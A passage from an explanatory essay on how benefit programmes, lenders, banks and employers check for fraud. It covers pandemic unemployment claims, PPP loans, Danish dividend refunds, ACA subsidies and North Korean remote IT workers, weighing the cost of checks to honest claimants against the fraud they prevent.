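States adopted many of the checks only after July 2020. Between April and July they had already drawn $281 billion for the three temporary programmes, more than in the next eight months together. Officials told GAO that new checks had helped. In one state, extra identity checks ended a surge in thefts of genuine claimants' benefits. But the survey did not compare fraud rates, so it cannot show whether states with more checks lost less. GAO also did not verify the states' answers or ask whether each check covered every claim.

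The inspector general's 2022 audit comes closer to an answer because it compared two kinds of claim from the same states and the same six months. Auditors drew 214 claims at random from California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. Of the 98 PUA claims, 22 (22%) were probably fraudulent, compared with 3 of the 116 ordinary unemployment claims (under 3%). The samples are small, so the margins of error are wide, roughly 15% to 32% for PUA and 1% to 7% for ordinary claims, but the ranges do not overlap. The same agencies handled both kinds of claim, with the same old computers and the same flood of applications, and both kinds of claimant could receive the $600 supplement.

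In the three years before the pandemic, the four states lost an estimated 2.8% of their unemployment benefits to fraud, close to the auditors' figure of 3 in 116 ordinary claims (2.6%). The match may be partly luck, because the auditors counted claims instead of dollars and used a different method. Still, if the emergency alone had been enough to cause mass fraud, it should have shown up clearly in the ordinary programme too.

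The audit has other limits. The inspector general picked the four states partly because they looked risky. PUA also served different people from the ordinary programme, and many had no employer who could confirm their claims, so the comparison measures the effect of lacking independent confirmation as well as the effect of self-certification. It may also exaggerate how much fraud a check would have prevented overall, because thieves went where entry was easiest, and some would have tried the ordinary programme if PUA had been better protected.

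Losses to fraud seem to have varied widely among states under the same federal rule on self-certification. Across both kinds of claim, the auditors estimated that fraud took 19.2% of the money in California, 7.8% in Georgia, 3.9% in Michigan and 2.2% in Kentucky. These figures are rough because they are based on about fifty claims per state, but local practice or the thieves' preference for California probably mattered as well as self-certification.

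The later requirement for documents did not solve the problem by itself. The auditors looked at 40 more PUA claims from early 2021, after the law had changed, and found that the state had paid 18 of them without the required documents. GAO found that one state had accepted a tax form printed in several fonts, with a Social Security number that did not match the applicant's.

Software could have caught much of the fraud by comparing claims, without requiring anything more from claimants. The 25 likely fraudsters among the 214 claims had links to 603 claims in 24 states, and about 60% of those claims succeeded. One of them listed the same three-bedroom house as 90 other claims. An email address in GAO's sample appeared on more than 2,000 other payments. States could make such comparisons even during the emergency. In July 2020 Maryland announced that it had blocked about 47,000 fraudulent claims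 worth about $500 million. Yet only 34 of the 53 state and territorial systems were using the shared database that year, and many of those did not run every claim through it.

### Denmark's dividend refunds

Denmark lost money through a similar gap in ordinary times. Danish companies withhold 27% tax from the dividends they pay, and some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, can claim it back under tax treaties. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid about 12.7 billion kroner, close to $2 billion, in refunds that it later said it had not owed. Agents applied on behalf of hundreds of small pension plans and companies, and each application included a note from a financial firm recording a shareholding, a dividend and the tax withheld. These notes were stand-in evidence, meaning a document, video or record that an institution accepts in place of the fact it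 is meant to prove. According to the Danish authorities, the claimants had never owned the shares and had no tax withheld.

SKAT had cut thousands of jobs over the previous decade, and only a handful of employees handled the refunds. Its internal auditors had warned of weaknesses in the procedure before it paid out most of the money. In 2016 Denmark's national audit office criticised SKAT for paying without checking that claimants owned the shares or that anyone had withheld the tax.

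In December 2024 a Danish court sentenced Sanjay Shah, the British trader whose firm was behind many of the claims, to 12 years in prison. But in October 2025 the High Court in London dismissed SKAT's lawsuit to recover about £1.4 billion from him and others. Mr Justice Andrew Baker held that SKAT had not proved that it paid because of a misrepresentation for which the defendants were liable, and described its controls as so weak that they barely existed. An institution that pays without checking claims may therefore find it harder to persuade a court that somebody deceived it.

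The Danish losses show that this kind of gap can open without an emergency. They are weaker evidence against cutting staff. SKAT's employees still handled the refund claims, so in a sense there was a human check, but they could not tell from the papers who owned the shares. Doubling the staff would have made little difference unless some of them had compared the claims with shareholder records or with the tax companies had paid.

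### Invented applicants for health insurance

GAO has also tested a benefits system by posing as fraudulent applicants. Under the Affordable Care Act, the federal government helps people with low and middle incomes buy private health insurance, usually by paying part of the premium directly to the insurer. People apply through a federal website or a broker, and the system compares their statements with government data. If the two don't match, the system should request documents.

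In October 2024 GAO applied for subsidised health cover in the names of four invented people. GAO (2025) told Congress that the system had approved all four, and that the government had paid about $2,350 a month for them in November and December. For 2025 GAO invented 20 more applicants. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reported, as a preliminary result, that 18 of the 20 still had subsidised cover in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) summarised the results.

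The 2024 tests show more about how the checks failed. GAO sent a false proof of citizenship, and the system recorded it as verified. In another case, The Washington Times reported, the government approved an applicant's estimated income based on documents that GAO had never sent. Other applicants received no request for documents. A check formally existed in each case, but postponing it gave the invented applicants months of coverage.

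GAO warned that such tests are illustrative and cannot show what share of real customers are fraudulent. Twenty-four applications are far too few to estimate that share, and auditors who know the rules may be better at cheating than most people. The tests do establish that the gap exists, and a thief needs only one route that works. GAO had got similar results between 2014 and 2016, so the weakness was about a decade old. It also found nearly 66,000 Social Security numbers each used for more than a year's worth of cover within 2024, although clerical errors could explain some of them.

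The subsidy goes to the insurer rather than the customer, so the people with most to gain from inventing customers are often brokers, who earn commission on each enrolment. *Obamacare exchange flaw exposed Americans to unexpected health plan switches, watchdog finds* (Revell and DiMella, 2026) covers a further GAO report, from July 2026, which found that the federal exchange lacked safeguards to stop unscrupulous brokers from enrolling people, or changing their plans, without permission. In such cases the government relies on the broker's word rather than the claimant's. A message asking the customer to confirm the change would provide an independent check, as long as the broker had not supplied the telephone number.

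### What checks cost people who are entitled to help

Checks are often hardest on people whom nobody suspects of anything. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe three kinds of burden on claimants. Claimants have to find out that a benefit exists and whether they qualify, then fill in forms, collect documents and attend appointments, and they have to put up with the stress and shame of proving their need to a stranger. Each step seems small to the official who designs it, but the people who most need help often have the least time, money and health to spare, so a few small steps can keep them from getting the benefit at all.

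Herd and Moynihan also argued that such burdens are often political choices. A government that doesn't want to cut a benefit openly can make it hard to claim and justify this as a defence against fraud. Fewer people then receive the benefit, and the office can present the drop as a success against fraud, though it may not know how many of the people who dropped out were cheating.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of friction "sludge". *Sludge and Ordeals* (2019) notes that the US government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on the public in 2015. Sunstein accepted that some of this paperwork protects public money, and that a tedious procedure can occasionally discourage people who have little need of a benefit, but he complained that officials seldom compare those gains with the losses. Like the OECD, he recommended sludge audits, and he wanted agencies to count the eligible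 people who drop out at each step.

The economists Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li measured such losses in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019). The US Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, had closed more than a hundred of the local offices where staff help people to apply. Deshpande and Li compared neighbourhoods whose nearest office had just closed with neighbourhoods whose nearest office would close some years later. Because both groups eventually lost an office, the second was a fair guide to what would have happened in the first without the closure. After a closure, applications fell by 10% and the number of people receiving disability benefits fell by 16%. These falls persisted, and were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

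The number of recipients fell by a larger share than the number of applicants. In an area where 100 people applied and 50 received the benefit before the closure, 90 would apply and 42 would receive it afterwards. If those who still applied fared as they would have without the closure, eight of the ten who gave up would have qualified, compared with half of all applicants before the closure. Some of the fall in recipients may instead come from people who applied without help and filled in the form badly. In both cases, the added difficulty kept out people the programme was meant to serve.

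This is strong evidence that obstacles do not reliably sort the deserving from the undeserving. It does not show that removing staff helps honest people, because the closures in this study removed staff and honest people were worse off. The clerk who checks a claim may also help the applicant make it. Deshpande and Li concluded that crowding at the remaining offices did more harm than the longer journeys, which suggests that applicants missed having somebody with time to help them.

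Speed was the strongest reason for PUA's design. People who had lost their income in April 2020 needed money for rent and food within weeks, and even a perfect check would have failed them if it took three months. Yet dropping the checks did not always get people paid quickly. The inspector general's 2022 audit estimated that at least 6.2 million people waited a month or longer for pandemic unemployment benefits. Simon called the choice between preventing fraud and paying people "a false dichotomy", arguing that fraudulent claims had sometimes kept eligible people from getting their benefits, but she gave no figures for this.

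The same check can also be worth having in one programme and harmful in another. Suppose it stops 90% of false claims and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. If 22% of claims are false, as in the PUA sample, then out of 1,000 claims it stops 198 false ones and refuses 39 honest ones. If 2.6% are false, as among the ordinary claims, it stops only 23 false ones and refuses 49 honest ones. An agency that keeps its emergency checks after the thieves have moved on may mostly turn away people who qualify. Errors against honest claimants can be severe, and they include wrongful penalties as well as refusals. A few years before the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency falsely accused thousands of claimants of fraud.

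Late checks bring the same danger on a large scale. In 2026 the Trump administration cancelled about 760,000 enrolments in Affordable Care Act plans, saying the customers were "phantoms". *After booting 760K off ACA health plans, the Trump administration adds some* (Appleby, 2026) reported in October that the government had since reinstated some of these customers, that not all had been phantoms, and that officials had given few details of how they chose whom to remove. Without those details, nobody outside the government can tell how many of the cancellations were right.

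The fall in enrolment doesn't settle the question either. Health officials attributed almost all of the decline to their action against fraud, but Appleby (2026), in *Kennedy, Oz Contend Fraud Crackdown, Not Skyrocketing Prices, Led Millions To Leave*, found that rising premiums had forced many people to give up their insurance. The total falls whether real customers leave because they can no longer afford the premiums or the government removes invented ones.

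Some checks require almost no effort from the claimant. Herd and Moynihan gave the example of Social Security, the American state pension. The government records people's earnings throughout their working lives, so they do not have to prove decades of wages when they retire. The same records make it hard to claim a pension for work never done. But they took years to build, and in spring 2020 many states had nothing comparable for the self-employed.

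## Lenders and banks that save on checks while others bear the loss

States paid pandemic unemployment claims with federal money, so a false claim cost them little. Private lenders in another American relief programme had even less reason to check, because the government covered their losses and paid them a fee for every loan. Such an institution tends to cut its checks too far, because it keeps the savings while someone else pays for the fraud.

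Suppose a lender receives ten applications for loans of $20,000, and one of them is false. The lender earns $2,500 on each loan it makes, and the government guarantees every loan in full. A check that would catch the false application costs $100 per applicant.

- Without the check, the lender earns 10 × $2,500 = $25,000, and the government loses $22,500 on the false loan and its fee.
- With the check, the lender earns 9 × $2,500 − 10 × $100 = $21,500, and the government loses nothing to fraud.

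The check would save the government $22,500, but it costs the lender $3,500, so the lender has a reason to skip it. If the lender had to bear more than 17.5% of the $20,000 loss, or $3,500, the check would save the lender money. With a smaller fee of $1,000 a loan, the check would cost the lender only $2,000, and that share would fall to 10%.

### Fees without losses in the Paycheck Protection Program

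The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent $793 billion to small American businesses between April 2020 and June 2021. A business could borrow two and a half months' payroll, and the government cancelled the debt if the owner spent the money on wages, rent and similar costs. Banks and online lenders handled the applications, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed the loans in full. Lenders at first earned a fee of 5% on small loans. In 2021, the fee on new loans under $50,000 rose to $2,500 or half the loan, whichever was less. A $20,000 loan earned a lender $1,000 in 2020 and $2,500 in 2021.

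Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched public data on these loans for signs of false applications. They found that the signs were concentrated among certain online lenders, known as fintechs. The first draft of the paper, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), explains how the four main signs worked:

- A company was missing from its state's business register, had closed before it got the loan, or had registered after the programme's cut-off date of 15 February 2020.
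- Several loans went to the same home address in the same round of lending. One modest house near Chicago received 14, and 13 of the companies named had registered only shortly before.
- The loan implied that each worker earned more than three times the local average for the industry. Because a loan covered two and a half months' pay, multiplying the amount per worker by 4.8 gives the annual wage. A one-person business that borrowed $20,833 was claiming $100,000 a year, the most the programme would cover.
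- The owner reported at least three more jobs to another relief programme, which paid $1,000 per employee up to $10,000. Many borrowers claimed ten employees there and one here.

The warning signs tended to occur together on the same loans. A loan with implausibly high pay had about 14 times the usual odds of also showing inflated job numbers. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as a misspelt company name, but innocent errors should be scattered across loans more or less at random.

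The researchers then compared the four signs with other evidence, such as criminal records and suspiciously similar loans. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, given to a congressional subcommittee in July 2022, reports that fintech borrowers were more than 3.4 times as likely as others to have a felony record, and that borrowers with flagged loans were also more likely to have one. In many counties, lenders had made more loans to an industry than there were businesses in it, according to the census. In downtown Chicago, 938 borrowers said they grew miscellaneous crops, and each received $20,000.

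The totals changed as the SBA corrected its data and the researchers revised their methods. The table's later loan counts come from Griffin's testimony. Its later percentages come from *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article by Texas McCombs, the business school where Griffin and Kruger teach. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) gives the $64.2 billion as the 2023 paper's estimate.

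| | August 2021 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans examined | 10.7 million | 11.5 million |
| Loans with at least one main sign | 1.8 million | 1.41 million |
| Value of those loans | $76 billion | $64.2 billion |
| Share of all loans | 17.3% | 12% |
| Share of fintech loans | 31.4% | 23% |
| Additional measures used as cross-checks | 5 | 7 |

The draft put the rate for traditional banks at 11.6%. The later figures imply about 8%, so fintech loans were still roughly three times as likely to show a sign. A broader estimate, which also counted loans beyond the number of known businesses, came to $117.3 billion, or 14.8% of the programme.

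The programme's purpose was to get money out quickly, but haste probably does not fully explain such figures, because banks and fintech lenders started out almost level, when the rush was greatest. In April 2020, according to Griffin and colleagues, the median county had signs of misreporting on 6.1% of bank loans and 6.9% of fintech loans. By May 2021 the rates were 10.0% and 28.7%.

Part of the rise came from borrowers copying one another. The 2024 paper found 136 social media groups that discussed pandemic relief, and matched more than 17,600 of their members to loans. Members of groups that used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang for instructions for getting a loan, had much higher rates of suspicious loans. Members also tended to use the fintech lender their group discussed most. This resembles the trade in "canned claims" that Sparrow found in health insurance, except that strangers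 now publicly shared the combination that worked.

The 2021 draft tested whether lenders responded by becoming stricter. At traditional banks, a borrower whose first loan showed a sign of misreporting was 1.8 percentage points less likely to get a second loan from the same bank. At fintechs, such a sign made no statistically significant difference. Fintechs also expanded fastest in the areas where their earlier loans had looked most suspicious. The fee calculation predicts these patterns, but they can't establish what any lender knew or intended.

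The draft estimated that lenders had earned $36.2 billion in fees, of which $7.2 billion went to fintechs. Texas McCombs later put the total at $38 billion. Griffin told Congress that the four largest fintech lenders had made about $1 billion each. He added that the government was forgiving more than 90% of the suspicious loans, and that prosecutors had brought charges over fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

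### Whether the lenders or the government removed the check

The lenders were following government rules. Anthony (2022), in *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure?*, a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress and the SBA deliberately removed the safeguards. In April 2020 the SBA promised to "hold harmless" any lender that relied on a borrower's documents and word when the borrower asked for loan forgiveness. Later guidance called a "minimal review" of the borrower's calculations reasonable. GAO warned in June 2020 that this invited fraud, and the SBA objected. Anthony also points to Blueacorn, a company founded in April 2020 to find PPP applicants for lenders, which handled more than 900,000 loans in 2021, apparently without attracting the SBA's attention.

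The guarantee explains why lenders could be careless without bearing the losses, but every lender had it, and their rates of suspicious loans varied enormously. Online lending was not in itself the problem, since two large fintechs, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates. Both already supplied small businesses with services such as payments, accounts and payroll, and had reputations to protect. Their existing records may also have helped them to recognise real businesses, as a bank's knowledge of its customers can. The companies with the worst rates often had little business besides PPP lending, so they had less to lose from a scandal.

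The lenders also disputed the figures. Banking Dive reported in 2021 that Cross River, the largest fintech lender, said its fraud checks "far exceeded" what the government required and that its loans had saved more than 1.4 million jobs. Harvest, another large lender, said it had systems to catch fraud and objected to being called a fintech. Capital Plus complained that the study counted loans it had never made, saying it had declined more than 20% of the loans the SBA's website listed as approved or funded.

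Dominitz (2022) set out the fullest technical objection in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud*, which Blueacorn funded. He argued that the signs of potential misreporting unfairly cast suspicion on very small firms. Of the businesses that borrowed through Blueacorn's partner lenders, 99.8% reported a single job and over 90% gave a home address, compared with about 35% and 42% at traditional lenders. He also found that nearly 300,000 loans had disappeared from the SBA's data by January 2022, probably because lenders had cancelled many of them. Blueacorn's partners accounted for 40% of those loans but only 8% of the original total, which suggests that they had stopped some bad loans.

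The later version of the study uses the January 2022 data, which largely resolves the complaint about cancelled loans. The objection about small firms is partly right. When the 2021 draft compared similarly sized loans to the same type of business in the same area and industry, the gap between fintechs and banks shrank but did not close. For implausibly high pay, it was still 9.4 percentage points.

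Dominitz's last objection stands. Nobody knows what share of the flagged loans were fraudulent, or how many fraudulent loans showed no warning signs. In 2023, the SBA's inspector general identified $64 billion in potentially fraudulent PPP loans, but that figure also rests on warning signs. Griffin, who owns a firm that investigates financial fraud, accepted that the measures "inevitably contain some false positives" but argued that they missed many other fraudulent loans.

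### Who got loans when banks automated

Manual checks had also kept out honest borrowers. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2022), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations. Fintechs made 17.4% of the PPP loans in the study's sample but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of small banks' loans and 26.5% of fintechs' loans.

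That contrast could reflect differences between the lenders' customers, so Howell and colleagues also followed some small banks that handed their loan processing to a software supplier during the programme. Before the change, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned firms. Afterwards the share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after accounting for loan size, location and other features of the firm.

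A third test used Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks or fintechs almost at random, without letting applicants choose. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a bank were 3.9 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar firms to get a loan from it, while fintechs were equally likely to lend to both groups. Being sent to a bank also made Black-owned firms 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan at all.

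Automation helped partly by making small loans cheaper to process and by reaching areas with few bank branches. Howell and colleagues concluded that it also left less room for racial prejudice. Banks had far more applications than they could handle, so staff had to decide whose to process first. Automation had a larger effect in places where measures such as racist internet searches suggested more hostility to Black people.

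Howell and colleagues found no sign that false applications came disproportionately from Black-owned firms. If they had, lax fintechs would have lent to more of these firms without being any fairer. Among the prosecuted loans that the researchers could match to an owner's predicted race, 8.4% went to Black-owned firms, almost the same as their 8.6% share of all loans. Fintechs made 46% of the prosecuted loans, which is consistent with the finding that they let in more fraud. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the matched sample has only 191 firms and prosecutors chose the cases.

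Howell and colleagues also argued that the signs of misreporting tend to flag honest Black-owned firms. Two of their three examples are weak. They noted that sole traders need not register with a state, but the 2021 draft counted a missing registration as a sign only for companies that must register. They also worried about small firms in apartment buildings, but the draft excluded addresses known to be apartment buildings. Their third example is sound, because the test for high pay can flag only loans in industries where average pay is below $33,333, and Black owners are more likely to work in those industries.

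Both sets of findings can be true, because a check can reject honest applicants or approve false ones. In a hypothetical pool of 900 honest applicants and 100 false ones, overworked and sometimes prejudiced staff might approve 600 of the honest and 20 of the false, while software might approve 850 and 80. Switching to software would then get loans to another 250 honest owners, but it would also raise the false share of loans from 3% to 9%. The two studies also cover different periods. Howell and colleagues used only first loans made before 24 February 2021, and the fintechs' highest rates of suspicious lending came later that spring.

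### A document that honest firms already had

There were ways to reduce fraud without giving the decision back to biased staff. In January 2021 the SBA began to require that any firm seeking a second loan of more than $150,000 prove, before getting the money, that its revenue had fallen by at least 25%. A tax return or bank statements were enough. Firms seeking less had to meet the same condition but did not have to prove it in advance.

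In *Screen Now, Save Later?*, Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023) compared firms whose first loans were above the limit with firms whose first loans were below it, before and after the new rule. Irregularities, such as loans larger than the rules allowed, fell among the firms that now faced the check. They estimated that the check prevented overpayments of $3,551 per firm, or $744 million across about 209,000 firms.

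Many borrowers avoided the check by asking for $150,000 or slightly less. Firms with irregularities in their first loans did this much more often than firms with clean records, which suggests that the paperwork itself was not much of a burden. Even this evasion saved money, because a dishonest firm had to accept a smaller loan. Aman-Rana and colleagues estimated that the same check in 2020 would have brought the total saving to $1.5 billion.

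That is small compared with $64.2 billion, and the check didn't cover the one-person businesses that made up most of the fintechs' customers, because their typical loan of $20,000 was far below the limit. Extending the requirement to them might have caught more fraud, but some sole traders keep poor records, and the study can't show how many honest ones would have given up on applying.

### TD Bank's frozen budget

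Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program passed their losses to the government. When a bank fails to notice money laundering, it keeps the deposits and fees, while the victims of the crimes that produced the money bear the harm. American law therefore requires banks to look for and report suspicious transactions, and punishes those that don't.

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the rules on preventing it. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, senior executives had put a "flat cost paradigm" ahead of updating the controls. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks* (2024), explains that this meant no budget, including the one for preventing money laundering, was to rise from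 one year to the next.

The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* reports that the bank's system for monitoring transactions hardly changed from 2014 to 2022, even as the bank introduced new products. The system did not automatically monitor most cheques or any domestic electronic transfers through the clearing network that American banks share. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of the bank's transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, but the system was unlikely to detect a launderer who used one of the unmonitored routes.

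Criminals exploited the bank's weaknesses. In a statement published by the Justice Department, the US Attorney for New Jersey said one network "dumped piles of cash on the bank's counters" and another allegedly used cash machines to withdraw 40 to 50 times the daily limit for personal accounts.

TD Bank left an exploitable gap, but it is a poor example of removing a human check, because the official account describes a failure to extend automated monitoring rather than the dismissal of a reviewer. Staff were present at the counters where the cash arrived, and that was not enough. The case is closer to that of the clerk whose caseload grows until she can no longer check it, because the bank kept its controls while its business outgrew them. The remedy also had to include more software, since no workforce could read $18.3 trillion worth of transactions.

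The bank agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion to settle the Justice Department's case, about one cent for every $100 that went unmonitored. Whether that deters other banks depends, as with false benefit claims, on how much they gain and how likely they are to be caught. A fine that comes ten years after the savings began also does little to deter executives, who may have left by then.

### Monzo's customers at Buckingham Palace

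A bank can also outgrow its checks within a few years. In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial conduct regulator, fined the app-based bank Monzo £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime between October 2018 and August 2020. Monzo had grown from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022. It had accepted some customers who gave London landmarks, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street, as their home address.

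A program that checked addresses against a list of landmarks would have caught those addresses, but not a less obvious false one. Mailing a code to the address and asking the customer to enter it would have been a better test, because it shows whether the customer can receive letters there.

The regulator told Monzo in August 2020 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but the bank took on more than 34,000 of them by June 2022. Monzo gained from each new customer, while much of the harm from a criminal's account would have fallen on people who banked elsewhere. The fine came to less than £4 for each customer it had in 2022.

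### Making banks share the loss

Britain has since made banks bear some of that loss. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder or the police. Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 each. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half. Under an earlier voluntary code the receiving bank usually paid little, even though it had given the criminal an account.

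Bearing half the loss gives the receiving bank a much stronger incentive to check than bearing none, but a weaker one than bearing all of it. If one new account in 1,000 belongs to a criminal who takes £10,000 through it, the average loss is £10 per account opened, and the bank's half is £5. The bank would gain from a £3 check that stopped the fraud but not from a £7 check, even though the £7 check would cost less than the fraud it prevented.

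The early figures do not show a clear effect. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that cases of this fraud fell by 20% in 2024 and the amount stolen by 2%, to £450.7 million, but most of that year came before the new rule. In the first half of 2025, cases fell by 8% from a year earlier while losses rose by 12%, to £257.5 million. In late October 2024, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer, so a fall in fraud could have come from either change. The figures also depend on the criminals' methods as well as on how carefully banks check.

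Making banks pay for fraud can also make them too cautious. If a bank loses little by refusing a customer, it may turn away honest people who look risky, or delay payments they need to make. Governments, unlike the PPP lenders, are tempted to require too many checks, because they can leave banks to pay for them. Anthony contrasts the $210 million budget of the US Treasury's financial crime agency with the $26 billion that he says financial institutions spend on complying with its rules.

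## Hiring people whom nobody has met

An employer seems to have a stronger reason to check for impostors than the lenders had, because it pays their wages itself. That reason is weaker if an impostor does the work well enough to earn his salary, because most of the harm then falls on other people, including the person whose name he uses. North Korean software developers have held remote jobs at American companies under stolen names and passed their pay to their government, which spends some of it on nuclear weapons. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* cites a US Treasury estimate that such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FBI was investigating a federal agency's hiring of one of these workers.

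Employers usually check remote hires several times, but nearly all of the checks rely on indirect evidence, such as a scanned ID card or a video image.

### What each step of a remote hire establishes

Suppose a company in Ohio hires a developer who says he lives in Texas, and nobody from the company ever meets him.

| Step | What the company checks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | The experience described fits the job | The history is true and belongs to the applicant |
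| Video interview | The person on screen can answer the questions | The same person will do the work |
| Identity document | The card looks genuine and the photograph resembles the face on screen | The card is real and nobody has altered the video |
| Database match | A real person with these details may work in the United States | The applicant is that person |
| Laptop delivery | The parcel arrives and the computer connects from an American address | The new employee lives there and is using the computer |

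A thief with a complete stolen identity who passes one of the five checks will probably pass the others, because he has the name, date of birth and Social Security number that must match across the résumé, the document and the database. The five checks would be strong protection if their errors were independent, as they are in Landau's arithmetic.

North Korean IT workers have deceived employers even in live interviews. Gerut (2025), in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*, reported on an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the workers had infiltrated more than 320 companies in a year. They used AI to alter photographs, suggest answers during interviews and pass coding tests. CrowdStrike thought it very likely that they also swapped their faces live on video, which would let one worker interview several times for the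 same job under different names. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes interviews in which an accomplice appears on camera while the real worker moves the technical discussion to a phone or chat.

The new employee may then report a medical or family emergency and ask the company to send his laptop to a different address. The company cannot easily tell whether the emergency is real.

### Hundreds of laptops in American homes

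In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison for helping to run one of these schemes. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from about 2021 to October 2024 the group used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, including many of the largest. The scheme earned over $5 million for the North Korean government and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

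The employers sent their laptops to houses in the United States, where Kejia Wang's helpers kept hundreds of them running. The helpers attached devices called KVM switches, which let a person abroad control a laptop as if he were sitting in front of it. The employer would see a company laptop connecting from an American home. The two men also set up shell companies to make the workers appear to belong to legitimate American businesses. Employers paid these companies millions of dollars. The Wangs and four other American helpers earned nearly $700,000 between them.

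The losses included data as well as money. In early 2024 someone overseas used this access to take technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as export-restricted.

Another case suggests that such schemes can also put false information into government records. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reported charges announced that October over jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that one American lent the group his name and a fraudulent driving licence, and that the group filed false employment records with three federal agencies in the names of more than 25 victims. If such records accumulate, checks against government data could become less reliable, and the victims may have to explain income they never earned.

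### Inspecting documents over video

American employers have to examine each new employee's documents within three business days of the start of work. They must judge whether the documents appear genuine and relate to the person presenting them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023) explains why the department valued doing this in person. An employer who holds a card can feel the material it is printed on and see holograms and tiny print more clearly.

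In March 2020, during the pandemic, the department temporarily allowed employers to inspect documents remotely, and it later extended the measure until the end of July 2023. A lasting alternative took effect the next day for employers in good standing with E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that a new employee may work. The employee sends copies of the documents and then shows the same documents on a live video call. The employer keeps the copies and enters the details into E-Verify, which compares them with federal records.

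For a passport or a residence card, E-Verify also sends the employer the official photograph to compare with the one on the document. For driving licences, the department's notice describes checking the identity details but doesn't mention a photograph. A forged licence with a real person's details and an impostor's picture might therefore pass. Even a perfect match shows only that the identity belongs to a real person who has permission to work.

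The evidence does not show that remote inspection caused the fraud. The Department of Homeland Security could not determine whether fraud had changed under the temporary rules, and had no data comparing the new procedure with in-person inspection. The scheme in the October 2026 indictment allegedly began in 2019, before either rule existed. An accomplice can also present a forged card at an in-person inspection.

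The same lack of data makes the rule hard to defend with much confidence. The department concluded that its alternative was at least as secure as physical inspection, and promised to look for problems in later audits of employers. Those audits rely partly on the copies employers keep. An auditor may notice a poor forgery, but a good one will look as convincing in the file as it did on the call. Medicare's auditors had the same difficulty when they relied on medical records that doctors mailed to them.

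### Why a person on the call was not enough

Many of these workers passed interviews with people who could have turned them down. The interviewers failed to stop them because they saw only an image that the applicant controlled, so keeping people in the hiring process is not enough. The employers also needed to link the identity to a physical person. That required somebody to see the face and the document in the same room, and then make sure that the same person did the work.

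One meeting may not establish that the person who attends will do the work, because North Korean IT workers now pay Americans to stand in for them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) warns that these helpers appear on camera, take part in interviews, verify false identities and supply urine samples and fingerprints. A fingerprint test can then confirm that a real person attended, although somebody else will do the job. According to Otto, some North Koreans also pass the work on to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria.

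An employer could make this harder by handing over the laptop in person and later asking the same employee to come in and explain some of his recent work. A paid stand-in can collect a laptop but may struggle to explain code he didn't write. The FBI recommends "identity in depth", meaning layers of checks throughout employment, because no single sign reliably identifies these workers.

Requiring people to appear in person would also make the fraud harder to repeat. Gerut describes Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept 90 laptops at home and helped the workers get 309 jobs, which paid $17.1 million. The operation used nearly 70 stolen identities. Chapman could look after the laptops alone, but she could hardly have visited offices under all those identities. A scheme that needs a separate accomplice for each identity costs more and gives the police more people to find. The workers'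 growing use of paid stand-ins suggests that better checks have already made them bear some of this expense, though it also shows that they are willing to pay it.

Employers can use cheaper sources of confirmation as well:

- They can telephone a referee on a number they have looked up themselves, as a researcher at the security company CyberArk recommended to Gerut. A number supplied by the applicant may belong to an accomplice.
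- They can compare addresses and devices with other employers. Each of Chapman's victims might see only one laptop at her house, but a group of them could have noticed dozens. CrowdStrike has also found the workers reusing the same disguised video device across several jobs.
- They can benefit from a lock that the real owner of an identity places on it. The FBI advises people to consider E-Verify's Self-Lock for this purpose, but it helps only those who have heard of it.

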